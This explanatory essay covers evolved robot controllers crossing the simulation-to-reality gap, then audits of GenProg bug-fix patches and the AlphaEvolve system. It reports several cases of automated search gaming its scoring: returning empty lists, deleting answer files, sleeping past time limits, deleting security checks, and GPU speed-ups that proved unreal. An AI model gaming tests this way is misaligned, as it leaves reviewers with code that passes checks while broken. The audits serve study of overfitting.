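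| Feature of the simulation | Range from which each trial drew a value |
|---|---|
| Corridor width | 13 to 23 cm |
| Length of the first corridor | 40 to 60 cm |
| Length of the lit stretch | 2 to 12 cm |
| Starting direction | Up to 22.5° either side of straight ahead |
| Error added to wheel speed | Up to 1 cm per second either way |

The wheel error made the simulated robot curve when it should have gone straight, so a controller had to keep correcting its course. Jakobi also varied the distances at which the wall sensors began to respond and reached their maximum.

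The score for a trial was the distance travelled in both corridors, plus 100 for turning the right way. A robot that covered 50 units in the first corridor and 20 in the second scored 170 for a correct turn and 70 for a wrong one. With those distances, a controller that always turned left would average 120 if the lamp shone equally often from each side. The search averaged the scores from ten trials, so a controller had to remember the lamp's side to score well.

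Good controllers evolved in about 1,000 generations. Each generation produced 100 offspring, and for each one the algorithm evaluated the offspring and rescored both parents. Each of these three evaluations took ten trials of 15 seconds. The trials add up to 45 million seconds, or about 17 months of continuous driving, which the computer simulated in around four hours.

Jakobi loaded one evolved controller onto the Khepera and ran 60 consecutive trials, 20 in each of three corridor widths. The robot turned the right way every time, including in an 11 cm corridor, which was narrower than any in the simulation.

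Sixty successes in 60 trials is a strong result, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%. All the trials also used the same controller in one kind of maze. They show that a crude simulator can produce a reliable controller, which had been in doubt, but not how often the method does so.

The gantry was a harder test of the method because real vision is difficult to simulate. Under the disco lights, little about the brightness of a point in the camera image was predictable, but Jakobi found one rule that nearly always held. On a scale from 0 to 15, points on the black walls stayed between 0 and 13, and points on the white shapes were 14 or 15. The simulator followed this rule and returned arbitrary values for the floor and ceiling, where points could have any brightness. Jakobi reports that the resulting controllers told the triangle from the square under extremely noisy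 conditions and behaved very robustly. The controllers evolved on the real gantry had failed under the same lights.

### Eight legs and one simple rule

Jakobi's *Running Across the Reality Gap* describes controllers for an eight-legged robot about 30 cm long, with two motors in each leg. The robot had to walk forwards, turn away from objects beside it and back away from anything it bumped into. Such a robot is harder to model than a wheeled one in a corridor, because its legs can collide or pull against each other, or its belly can drag.

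Jakobi observed that a robot that walks well rarely makes the motions that are hard to model, so he built a simulator that was accurate enough for good walking and plainly wrong about bad walking. To calculate the speed of each side of the robot, it multiplied each leg's movement by how low the leg was and added up the results. In his example, two legs on one side swing 0.1 units backwards, pushing the robot forwards, while 0.8 of the way down. The other two swing 0.1 units forwards while 0.2 of the way down. Each pushing leg adds 0.08 (0.1 times 0.8) and each returning leg subtracts 0.02, so the side advances by 0.12.

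The model wrongly lets a leg in the air slow the robot down. A controller can therefore increase its score by lifting the returning legs as high as possible and pressing the pushing legs firmly down. This is also how the real robot should walk, so exploiting the error led to a better gait. Penalties for instability and for dragging the belly removed most other strategies.

It took about 3,500 generations, or 14 hours, to evolve controllers that made the real robot walk and avoid obstacles satisfactorily. Jakobi calls the transfer perfect, but admits that he can offer only "the bald statement of fact" because the robot had no sensors to record its leg positions. The published traces show the motor commands, not the robot's actual movements, so readers have to rely on his account of how well it walked.

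This experiment also tests only half of the method, because Jakobi found that the simulator matched the robot closely enough that he didn't need to randomise anything. A bug in an early version applied the penalty for instability at random, and the controllers still worked on the robot, so the task evidently left plenty of room for error.

He warned that the shortcut saves nothing for many robots, either because nobody knows in advance what successful behaviour will look like or because success involves physics as complicated as failure does. If there is too much random variation, the search may also find no controller that can cope with it.

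### Learning where the simulator can be trusted

Jakobi relied on the programmer to know which parts of the simulator were reliable. Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux in Paris developed the transferability approach, which uses tests on the robot to find this out. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes the aim as making the optimisation algorithm "aware of the limits of the simulation".

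The search first runs a few simulated controllers on the robot and measures how far each one's real behaviour differs from its simulated behaviour. It then fits a regression model that predicts this mismatch from a description of the simulated behaviour, such as the path of the robot's body. For instance, the model might learn that the simulator is inaccurate for gaits in which the robot leaves the ground. The search can then estimate the mismatch for thousands of controllers without running them on the robot.

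It then searches for controllers with a high simulated score and a low predicted mismatch. It treats these as separate goals, so nobody has to decide in advance how much simulated score to give up for a smaller mismatch. The table shows four hypothetical gaits.

| Gait | Distance in simulation | Predicted mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| A | 130 cm | 90 cm |
| B | 100 cm | 15 cm |
| C | 60 cm | 5 cm |
| D | 90 cm | 30 cm |

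Gait B is better than D on both counts, so the search can drop D. It keeps A, B and C because none of them is better than another on both. An ordinary search would choose A, but A's predicted mismatch is so large that it might cover only 40 cm on the robot. An engineer would probably try B instead.

*The Transferability Approach* (2013), the fuller account of the method by Koos, Mouret and Doncieux, describes tests on a navigation task with a small wheeled robot and a walking task with a four-legged robot. The method found efficient controllers that transferred well after about ten experiments on the physical robot, whereas evolution on the robot itself can require thousands of trials.

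A prediction from ten trials can be wrong for behaviour unlike anything the robot has tried. The search also avoids behaviour that the simulator predicts poorly, some of which might be excellent in reality. If a robot has to slide a foot to walk well, and the simulator models sliding badly, the search will tend to produce a slower gait that doesn't slide.

*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) extends the method by combining it with a search for many different walking gaits in a single run, so the robot can choose among them. Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues applied the method to DARwIn-OP, a small two-legged robot, in *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*. They optimised the estimated transfer alongside several measures of walking. Transfer is demanding for a two-legged robot because a modest error in the simulated balance can make it fall.

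### Controllers on transistor arrays

Garvie and colleagues combined the work on robots with the Sussex research on evolved circuits. Their controllers were circuits on a chip with 256 adjustable transistors. During evolution, a computer simulated the robot and its arena, but the circuit ran on the real chip. Any inaccuracy in the simulation was therefore limited to the robot and its surroundings.

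The robot had a camera under a cone-shaped mirror, which gave a view in every direction. The researchers divided a plywood arena of 85 by 114 cm into 5 cm squares and recorded the camera's view from each square, once with the robot facing north and once facing south. To simulate the view from any position, the program chose one of the nearest square's two pictures at random and rotated it to match the robot's direction. This gave realistic pictures without a detailed model of light. The sudden changes in the picture between squares and the random choice of picture also stopped controllers from depending on exact values in the pictures.

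The scoring gave more weight to a controller's bad trials. With six trials, the best score had a weight of 1, the second best 2, and so on up to 6 for the worst. The computer added the weighted scores and divided by 21, the sum of the weights. A controller that scores 1 in five trials and 0 in the sixth has an ordinary average of 0.83 but a weighted score of 15/21, or 0.71. An engineer who cares about reliability would usually prefer this method, because an excellent trial can't easily make up for a crash.

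The researchers first evolved controllers to avoid obstacles, then to find a red sheet of paper in an empty arena, and finally to find it among coloured cylinders that often hid it. All ten runs succeeded at every stage. They then tested one controller from each stage ten times on the robot, using the same scoring formula as in the search.

| Task | Average real score as a share of the simulated score |
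|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 95.1% |
| Finding the target in an empty arena | 96.3% |
| Finding the target among cylinders | 93.1% |

The losses are small, and the researchers attribute part of them to a floor that wasn't quite level. The figures are shares of a score, not the percentage of trials in which the robot succeeded.

Garvie and colleagues write that the controllers transferred "seamlessly", which describes the later trials better than the first ones. The early trials exposed the camera delay, motors that did not respond to weak commands, and a fault that left the front distance sensor nearly useless. The researchers added all of these to the simulator and evolved the controllers again, which was sensible and probably contributed a great deal to the good scores.

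The group also covered the skylights because changes in daylight disrupted the camera, so the trials don't show how the robot would cope with such changes. They hid everything above the arena walls from the controllers, in case a circuit came to depend on a lamp or a piece of furniture that someone might move. With one controller, the robot found a red box on an ordinary laboratory floor from up to 160 cm away, but the group had evolved that controller separately, with dark markers in the simulated arena to imitate the clutter.

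The circuits also failed to transfer between halves of the same chip. In ten runs, the group evolved obstacle avoidance using only the top half, then moved each winning circuit to the bottom half. All ten failed there, and in one case the simulated robot spun on the spot. The group then repeated the experiment, placing each circuit in the top or bottom half at random for each trial. All ten of these runs produced circuits that worked in both halves.

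This is clearer evidence for Thompson's proposal to score circuits on several pieces of hardware, because the same experiment failed without the precaution and succeeded with it. But the search had used both halves, so neither was a held-out test. The researchers had only one chip, so they did not test whether the circuits would work on another.

A related fault appeared when the group evolved circuits to recognise two spoken words. Some circuits scored better the more often the computer tested them, most likely because electric charge built up on the chip. When a new circuit discharged the chip, the whole population's scores suddenly dropped. Loading random circuits between tests solved the problem by preventing each circuit from benefiting from what the previous one had left behind.

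### A window and a stretch of open water

Most of these robots worked in arenas that their designers had built. *Behavior Trees for Evolutionary Robotics* (Scheper, Tijmons and colleagues, 2016) describes a test closer to a practical task, in which a flapping-wing aircraft had to find a window and fly through it using only its own sensors and processor. The aircraft, the DelFly Explorer, weighs 20 grams, including a 4-gram camera system with two lenses.

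The evolved controller succeeded in 88% of simulated flights but only 54% of real ones, even after the researchers had adjusted it by hand. They could adjust it because it was a behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions and actions that a person can read. If the aircraft turns too late, an engineer can find the condition responsible and change its threshold. In a neural network, the same behaviour might depend on dozens of connection strengths.

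The evolved controller's 54% success rate therefore reflects both evolution and human repair. A controller designed and tuned by the researchers succeeded in 46% of real flights, but it would take about 300 flights per controller to clearly distinguish a difference of 8 percentage points from chance. Evolution seems to have roughly matched a competent human designer on this task. The evolved controller still missed the window in almost half of its flights, so it isn't ready for use in a building.

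Duarte, Costa and colleagues (2016) evolved neural networks in simulation to control small boats, then tested them on up to ten real boats in open water. The boats had to gather, spread out, travel to a given place and patrol an area. Their paper, *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots*, reports that the real boats performed about as well as the simulated ones. In a final demonstration, the swarm used several of the evolved controllers in turn to carry out a complete environmental monitoring task.

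The boats had to cope with wind and waves, but they had some advantages over the DelFly, which had to fly through a window. They knew their positions from satellite navigation and could keep correcting their course. An error of a metre would put the DelFly into the wall, but it matters little to a boat that only has to stay roughly between its neighbours. Jakobi compares an easy transfer to hitting a barn door with a shotgun from five paces, and patrolling is closer to that than flying through a window is. The trials used at most ten boats for short missions, so they don't show how a large swarm would hold up over a season at sea.

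The boats also illustrate a fourth remedy, shielding the evolved controller from details that a simulator gets wrong. Scheper and de Croon (2017), in *Abstraction, Sensory-Motor Coordination, and the Reality Gap in Evolutionary Robotics*, call this abstraction. The controller receives processed information, such as the distance to a neighbour, instead of raw sensor readings. It outputs a general command, such as a speed and direction, which a conventional feedback loop converts into motor commands.

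Scheper and de Croon evolved two controllers, at different levels of abstraction, for a group of small aircraft that had to form a triangle with unequal sides. Both worked in simulation, but only the more abstract one worked on the real aircraft. But abstraction prevents evolution from discovering unusual ways to use the sensors or motors. Thompson faced a similar choice when he considered giving his circuits a clock.

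### Learned controllers and the older findings

Many roboticists now train controllers with reinforcement learning, which usually improves a neural network by trial and error instead of breeding a population. These controllers still face the reality gap, and Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in the survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, count closing it among the field's most pressing challenges. The basic explanation from the 1990s still applies, because any method that optimises a simulated score can exploit the simulator's errors.

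Their list of useful techniques includes abstraction and randomising the simulator, which roboticists now call domain randomisation. A typical version changes friction, masses and delays from one training run to the next, which closely resembles Jakobi's advice to vary a simulation from trial to trial.

Researchers still correct simulators with measurements from the robot. In *ASAP* (2025), He, Gao and colleagues first trained a controller in simulation to make a humanoid robot imitate human movements. They ran the controller on the real robot, recorded how its motion differed from the simulation, and trained a second network to make the simulator reproduce the difference. Then they continued training the controller in the corrected simulator. Garvie and colleagues had corrected their simulator by hand when they added the camera delay. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux instead used their real trials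 to steer the search away from behaviours that the simulator modelled inaccurately, without correcting the simulator.

Computing time is less of a concern now that graphics processors can simulate thousands of robots at once, so engineers have less reason to model a maze as two corridors. Jakobi's simpler point, that a controller only has to work in the situations it will meet, still holds. But engineers still have to choose what to randomise and by how much. If they vary the friction but forget the camera delay, a robot trained to turn quickly can drive past its target.

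## Audits: evolved bug fixes checked against tests they had not seen

Program repair has little trouble with the reality gap, because an evolved program runs on the same kind of machine it was tested on, while a robot controller evolved in simulation still has to work on the robot. Its weak point is the fitness function, which usually consists of tests that programmers wrote to check their own work. In 2015, two groups of researchers checked automatically generated bug fixes more thoroughly than those tests did and found that many were wrong.

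### How GenProg repairs a program

GenProg evolves patches, which are small changes to a program's code. Westley Weimer, ThanhVu Nguyen, Claire Le Goues and Stephanie Forrest presented it in 2009 for programs written in C. The user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests. Some tests already pass and describe behaviour the repair should keep, and at least one fails because of the bug.

GenProg narrows down where the bug might be by noting which statements run during the failing tests. It then creates a population of random patches, each of which deletes code at a suspect place or copies in code from elsewhere in the same program. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, explain that GenProg copies code because programs are often repetitive, and logic that is wrong in one place is likely to be right in another.

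GenProg scores a patch by applying it to the program, running the tests and taking a weighted count of those that pass. The search stops when a patch passes every test or the time runs out.

In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, a retrospective on GenProg, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) offer some reasons why evolving bug fixes works at all. Most bugs are small, so a patch of one or two lines is often enough. Programs also tolerate random changes better than one might expect. In the studies the paper cites, about 30% of random changes to source code did no harm.

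In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues (2012) reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each.

### Three loopholes

Researchers in the field already knew that a perfect test score could be worthless. Lehman and colleagues' collection of anecdotes includes three such cases.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. The tests did not check that the output contained the same numbers as the original list. A test that gave the program 3, 1, 2 and required exactly 1, 2, 3 would have rejected the empty list.

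In another repair experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the right answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. The scoring code treated missing answers as a perfect match, so the whole population got perfect scores, although the programs were still broken. Candidates should not have been able to alter the files used to judge them, and the scoring code should have stopped with an error when the answers were missing.

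A third fitness function limited each program's processor time, to stop programs from computing forever. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, and these never reached the limit because a sleeping program uses no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would have caught them.

In all three cases, the researchers changed the scoring or banned the behaviour, and the search eventually produced working programs. These failures were also easy to recognise once someone looked at them, whereas a patch that removes one feature from a large program is much harder to spot.

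### A patch that passes every test

In this invented example, a bank's program should refuse a withdrawal only if the amount is greater than the balance. The programmer typed "greater than or equal to" by mistake, so customers can't empty their accounts. The program has two tests, and an auditor later adds a third.

| Test | Required result | Faulty program | Patch 1: delete the check | Patch 2: correct the check |
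|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw 30 from 100 | 70 left | 70 left | 70 left | 70 left |
| Withdraw 100 from 100 | 0 left | Refused | 0 left | 0 left |
| **Supplied tests passed** | | **1 of 2** | **2 of 2** | **2 of 2** |
| Withdraw 150 from 100 (held out) | Refused | Refused | –50 left | Refused |

Both patches get the maximum fitness score, so the score gives no basis for choosing between them. GenProg would probably find the deletion first, because the deletion takes only one step. GenProg could make the correct repair only if the right check already existed elsewhere in the program. The deletion lets customers keep withdrawing money after their accounts are empty, which is worse for the bank than the original bug.

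The two supplied tests might have been enough for a human programmer, who would know why the check was there and wouldn't remove it to fix a typing error.

### Fifty-five reported fixes, two correct

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, downloaded the patches GenProg's developers had published, applied them and reran the tests. They did the same for two non-evolutionary systems, RSRepair (random search) and AE (deterministic search). They called a patch plausible if it gave the correct output on every supplied test, and correct if it removed the defect.

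Of GenProg's 414 published patches, 110 were plausible and 5 were correct. Those 5 fixed two of the 105 bugs. The table also includes Kali, a deliberately simple system that Qi and colleagues wrote for comparison. It can only remove functionality, by deleting code, returning early from a function, or forcing a condition to be always true or always false.

| System | Search | Bugs reported fixed | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion |
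|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | Evolutionary | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | Random | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | Deterministic | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | Deterministic, removal only | – | 27 | 3 | All, by design |

Because the scoring code was faulty, 304 of GenProg's patches were recorded as passing tests that they actually failed. For libtiff, a library that handles image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program ended with exit code 0, which normally signals success, and not whether the image was right. Qi and colleagues understood that libtiff's developers had written these scripts, so GenProg's team had inherited the problem.

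Patches to PHP, a programming language used for websites, could also interfere with their own scores, as with the deleted answer files. The patched version of PHP ran the test script, which was itself written in PHP. A bad patch could therefore crash the script, and the surrounding code recorded the crash as a pass.

Almost all of the plausible patches amounted to a single deletion, even when their code looked complicated. Typically, the bug was in a feature that only one test used, and removing the feature made that failing test pass.

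Some of these deletions would have been dangerous. One libtiff bug was a badly written check for integer overflow, which happens when a number is too large for the space reserved for it. The patches removed the check, which brought back an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the machine. Other patches left programs unable to do ordinary jobs such as decompressing files. The audit found these problems in a research benchmark that included a corrected version of the program for every bug, not in deployed software.

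Better tests alone didn't lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi and colleagues repaired the scoring code, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again on each bug for which it had produced an incorrect patch. It found 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all incorrect. After the researchers added tests that exposed those too, GenProg found no patches.

They suggest two explanations. The first is that GenProg's encoding might not be able to express the correct patch. SPR, a rival system, could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could make only three of those patches.

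The other explanation is that the score barely guided the search. Most of the bugs had a single failing test. With 50 tests, an unweighted count gives the unpatched program 49 and a plausible patch 50. A partly correct patch probably scores 49 too, so selection does not favor it over the unpatched program. Thompson had avoided this problem with his tone discriminator by giving half-finished circuits a partial score. Without partial scores, an evolutionary search can become little better than a random one, and RSRepair's developers reported that random search found patches faster than GenProg.

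Two of the auditors, Long and Martin Rinard, had some stake in the result because they had built the rival systems SPR and Prophet. Prophet learns from past human fixes, and the paper credits it with correct patches for 14 of the bugs. The benchmark was also harder than it sounds, because 36 of its 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what a program did, not faults. But Qi and colleagues published a test to expose each incorrect patch they analysed, so anyone can check their verdict.

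GenProg's developers also deserve credit for publishing the patches and scoring code, which made the audit possible. Qi and colleagues wanted to audit PAR, another well-known system, but couldn't get its patches despite repeated requests.

*Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) reports the same weakness in an experiment on Java programs. Researchers examined 84 patches by hand and counted nine bugs that test-based repair could correctly fix. Trivial and incorrect patches passed because the tests checked too little of what the program should do.

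### Marking with a second set of tests

Qi and colleagues had to judge each patch by hand. Smith and colleagues wanted a measurement that didn't depend on anyone's judgement, so they used held-out tests. Their team included Le Goues, one of GenProg's developers.

The researchers needed many buggy programs with two independent sets of tests, and found them in an introductory programming course at the University of California, Davis. The students wrote six small programs, such as one that finds the median of three numbers. The instructor's versions were only 13 to 24 lines long. The students' submissions included 998 different buggy programs.

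For each assignment, the instructor had written six to nine tests based on its description. The researchers made a second set with KLEE, a tool that generates inputs to exercise every branch of a program, using the instructor's solution as the reference. GenProg used only the instructor's tests while searching for a patch. The researchers then ran the KLEE tests on the finished patch.

They used the 778 programs that passed at least one of the instructor's tests and failed at least one. They gave GenProg a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the instructor's tests. For each program and each share of the tests, they ran it 20 times with different random choices, making 62,240 attempts in all. They tested RSRepair, which they call by its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair, the same way. AE always gives the same answer for the same program, so they ran a smaller trial with it.

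| System | Buggy programs for which it found a patch | Held-out tests passed by the median patch | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 59.9% | 75.0% | 68.7% |
| TrpAutoRepair (RSRepair) | 57.1% | 75.0% | 72.1% |
| AE | 35.7% | 50.0% | 64.2% |

These patches had all passed every test the system was given. The figure is the share of held-out tests passed, not the share of patches that were correct, so a patch that scores 75% on eight held-out tests fails two of them. It doesn't show that each patch broke a quarter of its program, because some of the held-out tests had already failed before the repair.

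For programs that already passed most of their tests, patches from GenProg and TrpAutoRepair were at least as likely to break a held-out test as to fix one. This counts against using the tools in practice, since software that people rely on usually passes most of its tests.

Patches overfitted less when the systems had all of the instructor's tests than when they had a quarter of them. The origin of the tests also mattered. When the researchers swapped the two sets, running GenProg with the KLEE tests and checking its patches against the instructor's tests, the patches did much worse. Engineers therefore can't assume that a test-generation tool will make up for having too few tests written by people.

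The students also overfitted, and their repairs failed some of the KLEE tests. They could submit a program as often as they liked and learn how many of the instructor's tests it passed, but not which ones. Smith and colleagues conclude that the automated tools did no worse than these beginners. The comparison is fair to GenProg, but few companies would let beginners change their software without supervision.

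Smith and colleagues tested only tiny programs, and they accept that this limits how far their results apply. Qi and colleagues studied large real programs, but their study has a different weakness because they judged the fixes by hand. The two studies are more convincing together because they reached similar conclusions by different methods.

### What GenProg's developers say

GenProg's developers have since corrected the benchmark. squaresLab's *Experiments*, a web page that collects the data behind the GenProg papers, marks the 105 bugs from 2012 as deprecated and points to a later collection with "important corrections".

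In their 2025 retrospective, Le Goues and colleagues accept that tests are always incomplete and that a patch can pass them without being right in general. But they think researchers have become too strict by comparing each patch with the fix the program's developer wrote, since there are endless ways to fix a bug and experienced programmers choose different ones.

One example is OpenLDAP, a directory server that an attacker could disable by sending very large request tags. GenProg removed a loop that checked these tags. This also limited them to 127, which the human fix did not do, but OpenLDAP defines only 30 tags, so in practice the two versions behave identically.

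The researchers also defend some deletions. In an experiment for their earlier work, GenProg closed a security hole in PHP but disabled PHP's ability to replace single characters in text. They then replayed 12,000 past PHP requests to a web server. The share of responses that differed by even one byte was not statistically different from zero. If an attack is under way and no programmer is available, losing a rarely used feature may well be better than leaving the hole open.

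This is a good argument about what should count as an acceptable repair, but it doesn't justify the original count of 55, because most of the 414 patches failed the supplied tests and so wouldn't count as repairs under any definition. The developers also chose the OpenLDAP case as an illustration, so it can't show how often a deletion is harmless. Past requests are also a set of tests, and they would miss a customer who needs the feature next month.

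According to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), researchers seldom measured whether repair tools' patches were really correct before Smith and colleagues' work, and simply counted those that passed the tests. In later studies, researchers usually compare patches by hand with the developer's fix. They may also use held-out tests, generated tests or fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of unusual inputs.

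Several newer tools generate extra tests to catch bad patches, but someone still has to supply the right answers. A tool can generate the withdrawal of 150 from an account with 100 in it, but not the bank's rule that the program should refuse. Smith and colleagues note that the old program's behaviour could sometimes serve as the answer. That would work here, because the faulty program did refuse, but it would fail wherever the old behaviour was the bug. Other researchers train models to predict from a patch's code whether it is correct.

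### Between a patch and production

Companies that use automated repair can have an engineer review each patch that passes the tests. The best-known system is Facebook's SapFix, which proposes fixes for crashes in the company's apps. When an automated testing tool called Sapienz finds a crash, SapFix can undo the change that caused it, apply a standard fix or try small mutations of the code. It then reruns the tests and sends a patch that passes to an engineer, who decides whether to accept it.

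SapFix is only partly a descendant of GenProg, since undoing a change or applying a standard fix involves no evolution. Getafix, another Facebook system, learns patterns from engineers' past fixes. Le Goues and colleagues count both systems as industrial deployments and also cite Bloomberg's introduction of automated repair.

Rerunning the tests rejects patches that don't stop the crash or that break something the tests cover, but a deletion like the one in the bank example would get through. Human review is the most important step because an engineer who knows the program has a good chance of noticing that a safety check is gone. The patches are short, which also helps.

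Review can fail too. Before the audits, another group of researchers asked programmers to do maintenance tasks on code with GenProg patches, and reported that they worked as accurately as with human patches and with less effort. Qi and colleagues point out that the GenProg patches were wrong and that nothing indicates whether any of the programmers noticed. However, nobody had asked the programmers to look for mistakes, so the study is weak evidence of what a careful reviewer would do.

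Le Goues and colleagues cite a 2024 study that tested more directly whether suggested patches help programmers. Programmers who saw a correct patch were far more likely to fix the bug than those who had only the tests. Seeing an overfitted patch made them less likely to fix it, but this effect was smaller than the benefit of a correct patch. Whether a tool helps overall therefore depends on how often its patches are correct. In Qi's audit, about one in 22 of GenProg's plausible patches was correct. At that rate, a reviewer would spend most of the time rejecting patches.

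Since 2012, researchers have paid less attention to systems that install patches without anyone checking them. Generated patches may have a more modest use in helping programmers find bugs. Kali's patches were rarely correct, but they often pointed to the exact lines that needed changing, and a programmer can use that information and discard the patch.

### Patches written by language models

Language models now write many patches, mostly without an evolutionary algorithm. A model predicts the new code from the old code and a description of the problem, so it can write a line that appears nowhere in the program. This removes one of GenProg's main limits, and means a language model could correct the bank's check directly.

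RSRepair and AE also overfitted, although neither uses evolution. Le, Thung and colleagues found the same problem in semantics-based repair, which works out a patch by logical analysis of the program. All these systems accept a patch because it passes a limited set of tests. Le Goues and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tests were still the standard way to guide repair, and that newer machine learning work also uses them to judge patches written in response to bug reports.

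The percentages from 2015 don't apply to language models. A model trained on large amounts of human code may be much less likely to delete a safety check than a search that picks deletions at random. Its wrong patches may also look more convincing. Le Goues and colleagues give no overfitting rate for language models, and the only way to measure one is to withhold some tests from the model and run them afterwards.

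Programmers in industry used to have little patience with tools that were often wrong. In recent conversations, Le Goues and colleagues found them more willing to take a slightly incorrect suggestion from a system like ChatGPT and correct it themselves. This is an informal impression, not a survey finding. If it is right, more patches of uncertain quality will reach reviewers, and Le Goues and colleagues expect that training programmers to assess them will become more important.

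## Developers' reports: evolved code in data centres and on graphics processors

Some newer systems put a language model inside an evolutionary algorithm. The model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the algorithm uses the scores to select which versions to keep. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that code evolved by its system, AlphaEvolve, was running in Google's data centres. The same year, Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, announced that its AI CUDA Engineer could make programs for graphics processors run 10 to 100 times faster, but outside users found within days that some of these speed-ups weren't real.

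### One cycle, step by step

Older systems for evolving programs, such as GenProg, relied on handwritten mutation rules. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) point out in *AlphaEvolve* that such rules are hard to design and may miss important features of a problem. A language model has learned from a lot of existing code, so it can suggest changes a programmer might try.

The engineer starts by supplying a complete program, marking the parts that the system may change, and describing the problem. The engineer also writes the evaluator, which runs a program and returns one or more scores. Novikov and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a program that learns to classify images:

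1. The system picks a parent from its database of earlier programs, and a few others as inspiration. In the illustration, the parent has an average score of 0.624 and an earlier program has 0.513.
2. It combines these programs, their scores and the engineer's instructions into a prompt.
3. The language model replies with edits, each giving some lines to find and the lines that should replace them. Here, the edits enlarge the neural network and change how it learns.
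4. The system makes the edits in a copy of the parent, which produces the child.
5. The evaluator runs the child and scores it. Easy tests can come first, so that a bad program fails before it uses much computing time.
6. The child enters the database with its scores and may later become a parent.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a stricter last step for encryption code, in which only correct and highly ranked programs go back into the database. The database also tries to keep different kinds of programs, such as short and long ones, so that one early success doesn't crowd out the rest. A database that sorted warehouse cart controllers by how early they brake would have kept a cautious one alongside the winner.

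AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of suggestions from its language model, and each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of suggestions, so engineers can use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate each one, which allows much more realistic tests.

Novikov and colleagues also tested whether the evolutionary part was necessary. They repeatedly gave the language model the same starting program instead of its best earlier attempts, and the results were worse on both mathematical tasks they tried. But if the evaluator rewards the wrong thing, a language model that makes better suggestions won't correct the score and may help the search reach that wrong result sooner.

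### The code Google put to use

Novikov and colleagues report four engineering results. The production times in the table also draw on the company's announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

| Evolved code | Gain reported by Google | Checks | Status in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity | Simulator, unseen workloads, then measurements across the fleet | In production for over a year |
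| Rule for dividing up matrix multiplications | 23% faster on average; 1% less training time for Gemini | Timing on real chips, with half the input sizes held out | In production |
| Attention code for a language model | Main part 32% faster, surrounding code 15% faster | Comparison with the original on random inputs, then expert review | Reported as a demonstration |
| Arithmetic circuit for an AI chip | Unnecessary bits removed; no figure given | Verification and review by the chip's designers | Integrated into an upcoming chip |

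The first rule works inside Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while some of its processor cores are idle, and those cores are then stranded because no new job fits. The evolved rule gives each machine a score, and Borg favours the machine with the highest:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* is the same share for memory. Suppose a job needs 2 cores and 4 GB of memory. On a machine with 4 free cores and 8 GB of free memory, both shares are 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 4 free cores and 40 GB, the memory share is 0.1 and the score is −5.8, so the job goes to the first machine. Two such jobs would use all the free cores and memory on the first machine, but on the second they would use all the free cores and leave 32 GB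 of memory unusable.

During the search, a simulator scored each rule on past workloads. The engineers then tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. After deploying it, they measured its effect across the whole fleet, and Novikov and colleagues say the measurements confirmed the simulator's results. The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine without room for it.

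These checks are stronger than those in most of the earlier cases. However, Novikov and colleagues give only the average gain, without the fleet data or the normal week-to-week variation, so an outsider can't judge how precisely Google could measure a change of 0.7%.

The second rule affects a kernel, a small program that carries out one heavily used calculation on a specialised processor. The rule chooses how to divide a large matrix multiplication into blocks but doesn't change the arithmetic, so a bad choice would slow the kernel without making its results wrong. The reported 23% speed-up of the kernel and 1% saving in training time are consistent if the kernel took up about a twentieth of that time, because the speed-up would save about 19% of that twentieth, or roughly 1% of the total. Google's two accounts differ on how much labour the search saved. The announcement says that experts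 took weeks to optimise such a kernel, while the white paper, dated two days later, says several months.

The attention code was riskier because an edit could change its output. Tests on random inputs would probably miss an error that occurs for only one input in a billion, so Google also had experts confirm that the final code was correct for all possible inputs.

The circuit is the weakest evidence of a gain. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the tools that later turn the design into a physical layout independently made the same improvement. Those tools would probably have removed the unnecessary bits from the finished chip anyway.

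### The claims made in 2026

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure. It quoted chief scientist Jeff Dean on an evolved circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google put it into its next generation of chips. The post didn't explain how the circuit differs from the one reported in 2025 or how much power or space it saves.

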